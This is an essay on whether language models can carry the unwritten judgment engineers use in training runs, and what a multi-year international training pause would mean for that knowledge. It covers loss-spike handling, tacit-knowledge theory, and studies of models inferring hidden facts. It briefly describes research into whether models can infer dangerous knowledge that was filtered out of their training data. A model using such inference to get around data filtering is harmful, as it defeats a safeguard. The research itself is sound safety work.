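# Whether language models can carry engineering judgment that was never written down

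## What tacit engineering judgment is, and why a training pause raises the question

In the training of large language models, engineering judgment is the ability to make good decisions about a training run before anyone knows how it will turn out. Some of it is codified knowledge, recorded in papers, code, equations or diagrams that a stranger can use. Some is tacit knowledge, which engineers use but have not put into words. Teams that train the largest models depend on both. If governments agreed to pause that training and the teams broke up, their trained models would remain, but people disagree about how much of the tacit knowledge those models contain.

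A recent training run shows both what engineers write down and what they leave unwritten. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), an unusually open account of how the team trained six models, describes trouble with the largest, which has 375 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It happened during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. Engineers follow progress through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Guessing blindly among the 250,624 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.4, so the model was briefly doing worse than blind guessing.

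Engineers call such a jump a loss spike. The team had saved a checkpoint, a stored copy of the model and the state of its training, about every 250 steps, so the run could restart from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked there. Rolling back much further, to step 196,000, finally got the run past that step. Then new spikes appeared further on, and near step 200,520 the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times before rolling back only 500 steps got it through.

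The team had written down part of its response in advance. Every 30 minutes a program reads the last 35 minutes of losses, and it sends the run back to a checkpoint if ten losses in a row exceed 0.97 and at least one of them exceeds 1.2. Anyone could copy that rule, but its thresholds suit only this run's loss range, and someone has to retune them when the range shifts. The rule deliberately lets the program return to the same checkpoint repeatedly, because the team wanted repeated failure at one step to call in an engineer, "who then decides how far to roll back". There is no rule for that decision, and the account of the episode gives the step numbers that worked but no procedure for choosing them.

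A manual could list the options for handling spikes. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on training efficiency, reports that the engineers training PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch of data that had set off the spike, while the team behind another model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the Ling developers' report on their models, describes skipping the offending update and feeding the same data back in later. The K2 Team's earlier report, *K2-V2* (2025), recommends rolling back only wide spikes and leaving narrow ones alone, since every restart uses computing time. An experienced engineer adds a choice among these options for the run at hand and a sense of when to stop retrying. But some of what passes for judgment may be patience and a large budget, since more than forty restarts from one checkpoint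 look a lot like trial and error.

Engineers make many of the most expensive decisions before a training run begins. They set the hyperparameters, which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters). They also choose the data mixture, meaning the shares of web text, code, mathematics and other sources. Nobody can afford to test every option at full size, so teams use small training runs, called proxy runs, to predict the results of a large one.

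Engineers have to interpret these predictions. In *K2-V2*, a 257-million-parameter pilot for the 70-billion-parameter model reached a slightly better loss when the learning rate fell to zero than when it stopped at a tenth of its peak (2.815 against 2.845). But during the main run, learning seemed to stall once the rate dropped below 1% of its peak, so the engineers changed the schedule. In *K2-Horizon*, the team forecast that the best mixture in 1.5-billion-parameter runs would be the worst of three candidates at 32 billion.

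### Codified and tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) of things that we "know but cannot tell". A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but may have no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We attend to a whole, such as a friend's face, while relying on its details, and because our attention is on the face, we cannot say which details we are using.

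Polanyi applied this to medical diagnosis. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but the list is useless to a student who has not learned to apply it at the bedside. Reading a loss curve may well be similar. The advice to roll back wide spikes is in the literature, but an engineer watching a spike form still has to judge whether it will be wide.

Polanyi thought some tacit knowledge could be made explicit. A study of a cyclist's movements can identify some of what she does, though she already knew how to do it before the study. So knowledge can count as tacit even if its owner could write it down. Polanyi also held a stronger thesis, that all understanding has a tacit part. A reader can use a written instruction only if he can connect it to the case in front of him, and when a teacher can't explain the connection, the pupil has to find it himself. On this view, whether something is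 codified depends partly on the reader. The K2 thresholds, for example, are a usable rule only for someone who can tell when a loss range has shifted, and they can mislead other readers.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who began in the 1970s by studying how physicists learned to build a new kind of laser, sorted tacit knowledge by what keeps it unwritten. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished three kinds:

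- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of the book, calls it tacit "for no deep reason": the person who has it is keeping a secret, or doesn't realize that the learner needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like balance on a bicycle. Collins thinks that people could in principle make it explicit, even though the cyclist herself cannot.
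- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group. The rules of a language are an example, and so is knowing how to ride in traffic, as opposed to merely staying upright. Collins says that nobody can make this explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future genius might.

Much training judgment looks relational, meaning that people could explain it but haven't. Developers who release a model's weights (its parameters) rarely release the data and decisions behind it, as the K2 Team complains. An engineer who settled on step 196,000 could probably have given some reason if a colleague had asked that week.

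The somatic kind is the least relevant here, because managing a training run doesn't depend on muscular skill. Spotting a bad curve by eye is perhaps a bodily skill of a sort, but instruments can take over much of it. In *K2-Horizon* the team scores each loss by its distance above the recent median, measured in units of the typical fluctuation, and counts any score above 5 as a spike.

Collective knowledge is harder to rule out. In Collins's example of a master baker, machines can do much of the work but cannot judge how much imperfection is acceptable in a finished loaf. A training team makes a similar judgment when it decides whether to accept a slightly damaged model or run more days of computing. Research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting their results, also requires this kind of judgment.

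The kinds usually come mixed, and according to Collins they feel alike to the learner. As long as nobody has written the knowledge down, the learner has to spend time with someone who has it, whichever kind it is. This makes it hard to estimate from outside how much of each kind a team has. If most training judgment is relational, a few months of thorough interviews before a team disperses might save most of it. If an important part is collective, that part may be lost when the group breaks up.

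### Why a pause raises the question

A training pause is an agreed halt or cap on frontier training, and some proposals would make it long enough for groups to dissolve. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, discusses Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming. Over five years, engineers take other jobs and forget some of what they knew. But if someone has kept a model's weights and the chips to run them, the model will respond to a question about loss spikes in 2040 as it did in 2035.

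The usual proposals leave existing models in place. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that training computation is a key determinant of what a model can do. Limits therefore tend to be set in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² FLOP in about a week.

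The largest K2 model uses about 24 billion of its parameters for each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which puts the model's pretraining at about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Going back from step 199,500 to step 196,000 discarded roughly 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, more than the draft's threshold for monitoring an entire run. The drafters count between 50 and 100 models that developers had trained above the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold by mid-2025. They would cap further training of these models at 10²³ FLOP, which assumes that the models will continue to exist.

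How fast know-how fades affects whether a pause can hold, because a country that suspects cheating needs time to respond. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of a pause, but only 5.74 months two years in, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing. His equation models the follower's progress as coming from its own research and from knowledge spreading from the leader, and neither term shrinks when experienced people leave. If skill does decay, the real catch-up time falls more slowly than he calculates. If stored models preserve the skill, his assumption is closer to right. Decay would also leave whoever lawfully restarted training in 2040 something of a beginner.

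The forum post *AI Breakout Time*, from September 2026, would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from there to dangerous capabilities. The post says that existing models already speed up the building of their successors, and it proposes destroying the weights of some of them for that reason. Its definition assumes the team is skilled. But if models can supply the skill, an inexperienced team with the right models might do nearly as well, which would make the choice of which weights to keep even more important.

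*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, assumes that knowledge, once spread, "cannot be uninvented". Sociologists have argued that nuclear weapons could be uninvented. The commentary's assumption is hardest to defend for tacit knowledge, which may never have spread beyond a few teams.

### What a model might do with a loss spike

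Asking whether a model "has" judgment runs together several abilities that can come apart. Take the spike at step 199,555 again.

A model might answer a question about how PaLM's engineers handled loss spikes by recalling text, if the answer was in its training data. The K2 Team tested for verbatim recall in *K2-V2* by giving the model sentences from problems in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and checking whether it continued with the exact next sentence. For the 2024 problems, it did so about 23% of the time.

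A language model might also infer something that its training texts imply but never state. Suppose a hundred public logs show engineers waiting out spikes of three or four steps and rolling back from spikes of a hundred and fifty. A model that learned to predict such logs could arrive at a working threshold for rolling back that no engineer ever wrote down.

A model might instead learn from results that someone places in its context, the text it reads when it answers. If the context included the failed restarts from step 199,500, the model could conclude that the next attempt should start from a much earlier step. Its weights do not change, so the lesson disappears with the context unless someone saves it.

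Or someone might update the model's weights based on outcomes. *K2-Horizon* describes doing this after pretraining. Its largest model worked on tasks such as search and tool use, a verifier scored the results, and training adjusted the weights to favour whatever had succeeded. Nobody needs to put the lesson into words. A pause could restrict this directly, because the draft treaty's cap on further training covers such updates, whereas recall, inference and learning from context require only running the model.

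People who disagree about what would survive a pause tend to take one of three views. The first is that models lack the judgment experts share only in talk, because models draw on what people have written. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) provides the basis for this view. The second is that unwritten judgment leaves traces in the text engineers do write, and a model trained on enough of that text can infer the judgment from them. The third is that what models know at the outset matters little, because they can rebuild the judgment by running experiments and learning from the results.

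## The view that models hold only what people wrote down

The first view rests on the claim that experts pass on much of what they know only through conversation and shared work. The best evidence for this comes from two cases, one involving a laser and the other a bomb, in which people with good documents had trouble reproducing what others could already do.

### Building a laser from published papers

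Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, followed British laboratories as they tried to copy a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was fairly small and inexpensive. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

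Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had hired someone who had worked there. Many went back for more help after a first attempt failed. The informant's own experience also mattered, since respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser himself.

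Secrecy was part of the problem. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article shows that you have done something but never enables anyone else to do it. Other scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the important details.

But the builders also left out details that they didn't know were important. Collins and Thorne retell the best example. The circuit diagram showed a heavy capacitor, which stores electric charge, joined by a lead to the laser's top electrode. A physicist working from the diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. People who had seen a working laser hung it upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, which kept the lead short. The field did not generally understand until later that a long lead has too much inductance, meaning that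 it resists rapid changes in current. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that people who had worked from articles built something that looked like a laser but "wouldn't lase".

Builders could also be too careful. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the job impossible. Another had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that sharing this would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. So part of what the papers left out was what a builder could safely ignore. A published training recipe has the same weakness if it lists forty settings without saying which five matter.

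Collins did not claim that written sources could never be enough, since a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything. He also said that his case probably suited his thesis unusually well, because the field was new and the work was experimental. One of his footnotes gives some evidence against the thesis. It describes a later article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory had started to build from it, first phoning its authors to check the tolerances, but Collins didn't yet know how the attempt would turn out. Still, the article suggests that much of the laser knowledge had stayed unwritten because the early papers were mainly claims to priority, and that someone had written much of it down within four years.

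### Weapons design after a halt

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned this kind of knowledge from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been "uninvented". A country could still make them again, but it would have to partly reinvent them, not just copy them. This is the closest precedent for the question about a training pause.

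MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, on unclassified matters only. According to a version of their article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the designers had well-established theory, the results of past tests, and computer programs of up to a million lines. They still insisted on the need for judgment, by which they meant a feel for what would work and for which parts of a program to trust. One designer had tried to put all of this into a classified textbook and failed because the subject was "too dynamic". Interviewees thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. The judgment was also partly collective, since younger designers took their simulation results to senior colleagues who had experience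 of tests.

Their other main evidence is the history of copying. Soviet designers had a spy's detailed description of the first American bomb, yet they took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original, as Mackenzie and Spinardi recount in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer, though several British scientists had worked on the original. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because some of the Soviet delay came from having to produce fissile material in a country devastated by war, and nobody can say how much came from missing skill.

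MacKenzie and Spinardi raise several objections to their own argument. They say readers should perhaps be somewhat sceptical of the testimony, because some of it was part of a campaign against a test ban and some may have been self-justification by a threatened elite. They also give three reasons not to overstate the effect of lost tacit knowledge. People starting again would know that the task was possible, could bring relevant skills from neighbouring industries, and might manage with something much cruder than earlier programmes had aimed for.

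All three reasons look stronger for AI training than for weapons. Everyone in 2040 would know that training a very large model works. Many people would have related skills, because the usual proposals leave small training runs legal and people would keep doing them. A team with spare chips could also use a simple recipe and accept the wasted computing. Reinvention after a pause would probably take time and computing, but it seems unlikely to be as slow as the weapons analogy suggests.

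A different danger is that confidence can grow when testing stops. During a three-year moratorium that began in 1958, staff at the laboratories became more confident in their computer programs, particularly as some senior people left. A test after the moratorium showed that the programs had badly underestimated certain effects of ageing. Gusterson (2005) describes laboratories that had again moved to simulation and were trying to train a new generation to look after devices it could not test. In The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*, senior scientists compare young designers immersed in simulation to "drunk drivers", who show less judgment but think they are doing fine. This is one generation's opinion of the next, so it deserves some discount, but it is a plausible picture of a long training pause. Engineers would keep forming opinions about large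 runs with no new ones to check them against, and a stored model consulted in 2040 would give advice that nobody had checked for five years.

### Speech in closed groups

Collins and Thorne apply the argument directly to language models. In their account, new scientific ideas begin in conversation among small groups of experts who trust each other. As a consensus forms, people write more of it down, and by the time the matter is settled, the written record is large and consistent. Models learn from that record, so they are reliable on settled questions but not on new ones.

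They count email and text messages as a continuation of conversation, provided the correspondents already know each other in person. So they are distinguishing closed groups from open ones more than speech from writing. When a training team discusses a loss spike, much of the discussion presumably happens in company chat channels, which outsiders never see but which the company could train a model on. The view is therefore weaker for a developer's internal model than for one that learned only from public text.

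Their main example is a paper that Collins sent to a small group of gravitational-wave physicists. A physics professor had written it, and it argued that the standard kind of detector could not do its job. The physicists recognized it as fringe work and decided not to study it, though one of them called it professionally done. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, of which Collins supplied the first from his knowledge of how scientists learn and the physicists gave the others:

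- Their training had directed their attention elsewhere.
- Something in the style was off, in ways they could not spell out.
- They had never heard of the journal.
- They had never heard of the author.
- They had never come across this article or a similar one by him.
- He had little record of scientific achievement.
- The journal and the paper drew on a closed circle of authors citing each other.
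- It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, and the time for those had passed.

Collins and Thorne say that the physicists' criteria are almost entirely tacit and come from socializing with other physicists. The list of criteria doesn't support this very well, because most of the items concern things on public record, such as who the author is, what he has published and who cites whom. A model trained on the physics literature would have decent evidence about all of these, and it might well pick up on style too. Collins and Thorne partly concede this when they say that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria in written sources.

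They reply that physicists would not accept a statistical measure of prominence in place of a sense of relevance, because it would rule out every radical innovation. Physicists do sometimes briefly consider a wild idea, as they did when Joe Weber, whom the community respected, claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than anyone had believed. A training team faces a similar choice whenever someone publishes a new optimizer (the procedure that updates a model's parameters) or a new way of filtering data. The team can try only a few of these at scale, and it has little reason to publish the ones that failed. If its sense of which ideas are worth trying comes largely from those failures, a model that has read only the published successes would lack that sense. This is probably the strongest form of the case for frontier training, and it depends much more on secrecy than on anything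 mysterious about speech.

Collins and Thorne also allow an exception for what they call hypernormal science, where researchers agree so completely on procedures that they make progress by working through many set puzzles. Their example is molecular biology, and they see no reason why machines shouldn't contribute there. Some training work fits that description, such as tuning a learning rate in small runs to get the lowest loss. Deciding what a model should be good at, and choosing data accordingly, doesn't fit nearly as well. So even on their account, machines could take over part of what engineers now do by judgment.

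### The Monty Hall prompts

Collins and Thorne use the Monty Hall problem to show that models depend on human text. A game-show host hides a car behind one of three doors and goats behind the other two. A contestant picks a door, the host opens a different one to reveal a goat, and the contestant may then switch to the remaining door. The first door has a 1/3 chance of hiding the car. Because the host always reveals a goat, the remaining door has a 2/3 chance, so the contestant should switch.

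In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. ChatGPT still advised switching, although the contestant could see where the car was. About a year later, models were answering correctly. Collins and Thorne argue that the models' reasoning had not improved. In their view, the models had new human text to draw on, presumably because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or developers had added a correction by hand.

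In April 2025, Collins and Thorne tried their own version of the Monty Hall problem, in which the survivors of an apocalypse play the game with a car and two goats. All 20 models recommended switching, and none considered that survivors might prefer a goat. Fourteen people also answered the question. Collins and Thorne discarded four of their replies, and the other ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

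The comparison is slightly less exact than it looks. The prompt never says which prize the contestant wants, so "switch" isn't as clearly wrong as it is with glass doors. Two of the discarded human replies were just "yes" and "no", and were excluded for giving no explanation. And people who receive a puzzle with an apocalypse in it probably assume that the apocalypse matters. But 20 out of 20 against 10 out of 10 is still a big gap, and it points to a real weakness in the models of that time, which overlooked the unfamiliar detail because the puzzle was familiar. Collins and Thorne call this overshadowing, and they cite an even plainer case in which GPT-4o, told that Schrödinger's cat was already dead when it went into the box, gave a 50% chance of finding it alive. A model with this weakness might recommend PaLM's remedy for a loss spike, skipping some data, when the log it was given pointed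 to a faulty chip.

Their explanation of the later successes is weaker. Once ChatGPT could handle glass doors, Collins tried a version with ordinary doors and goats that had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly. Collins and Thorne say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". This success is also slight evidence against their view, since it seems unlikely that anyone had discussed that version online. The model apparently applied a general point, that a contestant who can tell where the car is should pick it, to a case that the existing text did not cover.

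### What Karpathy said about unusual code

Some people who build models have reached a similar view from experience. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, released nanochat, a compact codebase for training a small chat model. He wrote nearly all of it by hand. In a post quoted on Hacker News, he said he had tried coding agents (models that write and run code on their own) a few times and found them "net unhelpful", possibly because the repository was "too far off the data distribution". In remarks excerpted by Simon Willison (2025), he added that agents are very good at things that appear often on the internet, and that nanochat was not one of them. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents were "cognitively lacking" and that it would take about a decade to work through their problems.

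This evidence is closer to the subject than lasers or game shows, because nanochat is training code. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* reproduces a part of the interview in which Karpathy said that models are "not very good at code that has never been written before", and that people building models are trying to write such code. Patel then pointed out that nanochat's architectural changes were presumably in a paper somewhere, and perhaps even in a public repository.

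If Patel was right, the agents were failing at things that people had written down, which is a different claim from Collins's. It suggests that the models of 2025 needed to see something many times before they could use it, and that one paper was not enough. This makes the outlook for a pause worse in one way, because a model that has read the K2 Team's public account of its forty-odd restarts only once, among trillions of tokens, might do no better than if the team had never published it. It also improves the outlook, because the obstacle would then be how well models learn from rare examples, which developers can work on.

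Within months, Karpathy's assessment of coding agents had changed a lot. In an early 2026 remark that Willison (2026) attributes to him, Karpathy says coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He adds "a number of asterisks" and is discussing programming in general, so the remark doesn't show that agents had become good at unusual training code. He credits the change to better models that stay coherent and persistent through long tasks. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models improve only when people write more. Programmers hadn't suddenly written down what they knew, though developers may well have trained the new models on different material.

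### How far the laser and the bomb resemble a training run

The most obvious difference between training a model and building a laser is that training is easier to copy. Collins mentions a British group that built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser. The copy failed, and the group gave up without finding out why. An engineer can copy training code, settings and a checkpoint exactly, although a rerun may still go differently, as the K2 Team's restarts showed. But the equivalent of an overlooked electrical lead would usually be in a file, where a stranger could find it by comparing a working version with a failing one.

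Copying files also passes on some of the habits that people used to learn through visits. Some of the laboratories that hung the capacitor upside down didn't understand inductance, but had picked up the habit from someone whose laser worked. A team that starts from another team's configuration file also picks up that team's habits, including the ones nobody can explain. But a model can't recall a file that its developers never saw.

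In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans count the bodily skill of handling equipment as crucial in disputes over replication, but that skill hardly enters into decisions about a training run. In disputed areas of science, researchers may also disagree about what a competent experiment should have found, which leaves them no independent way to check anyone's skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that weapons designers seldom had this problem, because hardly anyone disputed whether a test had succeeded. Automatic scoring removes the problem for training engineers, who get a loss value at every step. However, as the wiser weapons designers knew, a good result doesn't prove that the reasoning behind it was sound, because several explanations can fit the same test result or loss curve.

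The weapons case also shows that moving work onto computers doesn't by itself remove the need for judgment. By the 1980s the designers relied on enormous programs and the fastest machines in the world, but they said they still needed judgment because the programs were approximations and full-scale tests were few and expensive. Frontier training has both problems, since proxy runs only approximate large ones and few engineers have seen many large runs from start to finish. The analogy therefore holds fairly well here, as it does for secrecy among competitors.

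### Whether any test could refute the claim

Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication, because by then people will have written about it or developers will have put the answer in by hand. No result on a published puzzle could therefore count against their view, since they can attribute a later model's failure to missing text and its success to something people wrote or added.

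They also say that their claim "does not deny model-side improvements" from architecture, scale or training procedures, and only identifies a class of apparent improvements that come mainly from human writing. This modest claim is very likely true. But it doesn't establish whether a particular improvement belongs in the class, and it's much too weak to support their conclusion that the intelligence "is in the humans, not the LLMs".

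Elsewhere they make a bolder claim, that models fail on any new kind of question that the written record doesn't discuss. Researchers could test this by writing a hundred puzzles in which one odd detail changes the answer, keeping them private, and giving them to an older model and a newer one. If the newer model did much better, text about those particular puzzles could not be the reason, though it might still have been trained on more text about similar puzzles. To rule that out, the researchers could train several models of different sizes, or with different methods, on exactly the same text. Any difference in their scores would then have to come from the size or method. To test judgment about training models, the researchers could replace the puzzles with unpublished training runs whose outcomes they already knew.

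A defender of this view would give up most of it by replying that whatever a model gets right must have been implicit in what people wrote. If "what people wrote down" includes things no one ever stated, a model might recover a good deal of engineers' judgment from their logs and papers, which is the second view.

According to Collins and Thorne, models catch up with experts because experts keep talking and eventually write down what they have agreed on. If a pause broke up the teams that do frontier training, that process might stop in their field, leaving the most recent lessons known only to people who had moved to other jobs. Alternatively, engineers might be freer to publish if their employers were no longer competing. But a model stored in 2035 would not contain anything they wrote afterwards, so someone would have to supply it.

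## The view that models infer unwritten judgment from its traces in text

Engineers leave records of decisions that they never explain. They change a number in a settings file, submit a bug report, or restart a run and log the result. On the second view, a model can work out the unstated rules behind these decisions from the records.

The argument depends on pretraining adjusting a model's parameters to lower its prediction loss. Suppose public logs describe a thousand loss spikes. Engineers rolled back after half of them, and nearly always did so when the spike lasted more than twenty steps. A model that has learned only the overall rate gives "rolled back" a probability of one half each time, for a loss of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). A model that has learned the twenty-step rule can predict the decision with 95% confidence, and if it is right 95% of the time, its average loss falls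 to about 0.20. Training therefore favours learning the rule, even though the twenty-step threshold isn't written in any log.

Training gives a model little pressure to learn this judgment, though. Reducing the loss by about 0.5 on each of a thousand decisions, spread over a trillion tokens of training text, lowers the average loss by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. A model might never learn something that helps so little. It could also get much of the same reduction from a simpler cue. If engineers tend to write "here we go again" before rolling back, the model can predict the rollback from the phrase without using the loss curve. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes an image classifier that recognized horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's good scores didn't reveal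 the problem.

So a model could come to hold an unstated rule, but nothing in the argument guarantees that it will.

### What it takes for a model to hold a rule

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted a notion between two extremes. A program with a database of rules knows them explicitly, because it looks them up. At the other extreme, a system may merely conform to a rule, meaning that its behaviour matches the rule for whatever reason. A network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. He set three conditions:

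- Semantic description: the system's inputs and outputs must stand for something. Text does so easily.
- Causal systematicity: a single internal component must help produce all the answers that depend on the same fact or rule.
- Syntactic structure: inputs that share a meaning must also share some physical property, which sends them to that component.

A model with tacit knowledge of the twenty-step rule would use the same component for every long spike, whether the spike appeared in a log, a table or a paragraph of prose. A model that had memorized each incident separately would use a different component for each one. The two might give identical answers about past incidents, but researchers could tell them apart by altering a component. Changing the threshold from twenty steps to fifty in the first model would change its answers about every spike between those lengths, while altering one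 component of the second would change its answers about only one incident.

Davies thought that standard neural networks fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" slightly differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs have no exact property in common. Budding loosens the condition, saying it is enough that a language model places similar meanings close together in its internal space, so that it can process them in the same way. This seems reasonable, because the third condition is meant to ensure that the second is met, and researchers can test the second directly.

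Her evidence for the second condition is a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited facts inside GPT-J, an early language model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, for example, the model would mention passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way there. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left other facts unchanged, which is roughly what a shared component would produce. Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to carry over or disturbed unrelated facts. Another group later found that edits at different places in the network worked about as well, which makes it less clear that Meng and colleagues had found where the model stores a fact.

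Even if Budding is right, this falls well short of an engineer's judgment. In Davies's sense, "tacit" describes how a system stores a rule, whether or not people have written it down. A model can tacitly know where the Eiffel Tower is, even though anyone can look that up. The conditions also don't require the rule to be good, so a model that places the tower in Berlin may meet them too. Budding also sets aside whether such a state counts as knowledge in a stronger sense, which would usually involve justified belief and a grasp of the concepts.

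An engineer with judgment also knows when a rule stops applying. For instance, going back to an earlier checkpoint won't help when a long spike comes from a faulty chip. So Budding's case removes architecture as a reason to think that models can't hold unwritten rules. It doesn't settle whether they can learn such rules from text that never states them.

### Facts that no training document states

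Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Connecting the Dots*. They wanted to know whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by deleting every document that states it. They finetuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on a small dataset) on examples that each revealed very little about a hidden fact. They then asked the model about that fact without showing it the examples again or letting it reason in writing before it answered.

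In one task, the model learned to predict distances between well-known cities and "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so that no single distance would reveal it. The finetuned models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked to pick the city's typical food from a list that included foods from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

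| Task | What each example showed | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction from a numbered city to a known one | Which city it was | Correct name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | The coin's bias | Low accuracy, but a consistent lean towards the true bias |
| Functions | An input and its output | The formula | Correct for most simple formulas, weak on more complex ones |
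| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs, with no function named | Which two functions were in use | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | The value of each | 80% average probability on the correct value |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. They also tried putting up to 200 examples in GPT-3.5's context instead of finetuning it, which worked worse on every task. The finetuned models had therefore apparently learned the hidden facts during training and weren't just recalling examples when asked. But the comparison put the in-context method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the model could not reason step by step about the examples. Current models usually reason before answering, so they would presumably learn much more from such examples.

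These experiments show that a model can learn and state something that isn't stated in any of its training documents. But the task was easy in two ways. Each hidden city had about 5,000 training examples with no irrelevant text around them, whereas a public remark about a loss spike is surrounded by trillions of tokens on other subjects. GPT-3.5 had also already learned a great deal about Paris, so it only had to connect a new label to that information. An engineer's rule for rolling back may depend on several quantities at once and have no name for the model to connect it to. Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could make such inferences in the more complex cases that matter for safety.

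A 2025 follow-up by Betley and colleagues, *Tell Me About Yourself*, tested habits rather than facts. They finetuned models on examples of risky economic choices or insecure code, without ever describing the habit. The models could then describe it, and one trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure. This is closer to judgment, since much of an experienced engineer's judgment consists of habits of choice. A sceptic can reply that the model already had a concept of insecure code and that finetuning only led the model to apply it to itself. A habit of rolling back early might be learned the same way. A rule about when a particular data mixture will start to hurt performance probably wouldn't be, because the model has no existing concept of it.

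### Rules that a model extracted from experts' choices

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this view using replies from expert tutors in primary-school mathematics. They gave 320 short tutoring conversations to GPT-4o. Each conversation ended with a pupil's mistake and was paired with two replies to it, one from a novice tutor and one from an expert. The model then wrote out the steps that experts follow in deciding what to say. For comparison, Cho and colleagues used a three-step framework that earlier researchers had built from interviews with four expert tutors. This framework stands in for what experts can say about their own methods.

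They tested both sets of steps on new mistakes, scoring the replies from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's replies scored 0.25 points higher with the extracted steps than with the experts' own account. They also recruited people with no experience of tutoring mathematics, roughly 90 for each kind of guidance. Without guidance, these novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. The experts' account reduced the gap to 0.43 points, and with the extracted steps the novices scored about the same as the experts.

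If the same thing worked for training runs, it would matter a lot after a pause, because a restarted programme would be full of novices. But the advantage over the experts' account was clearest in how caring the replies sounded. Cho and colleagues found no significant advantage in either test on usefulness, meaning whether a reply helped the pupil find and fix the mistake. The extracted steps include acknowledging the pupil's effort and asking probing questions, which teachers have long recommended in print. GPT-4o scored about as well overall when it used general tips from a college's page for training tutors, although its replies then scored 0.4 points lower on usefulness.

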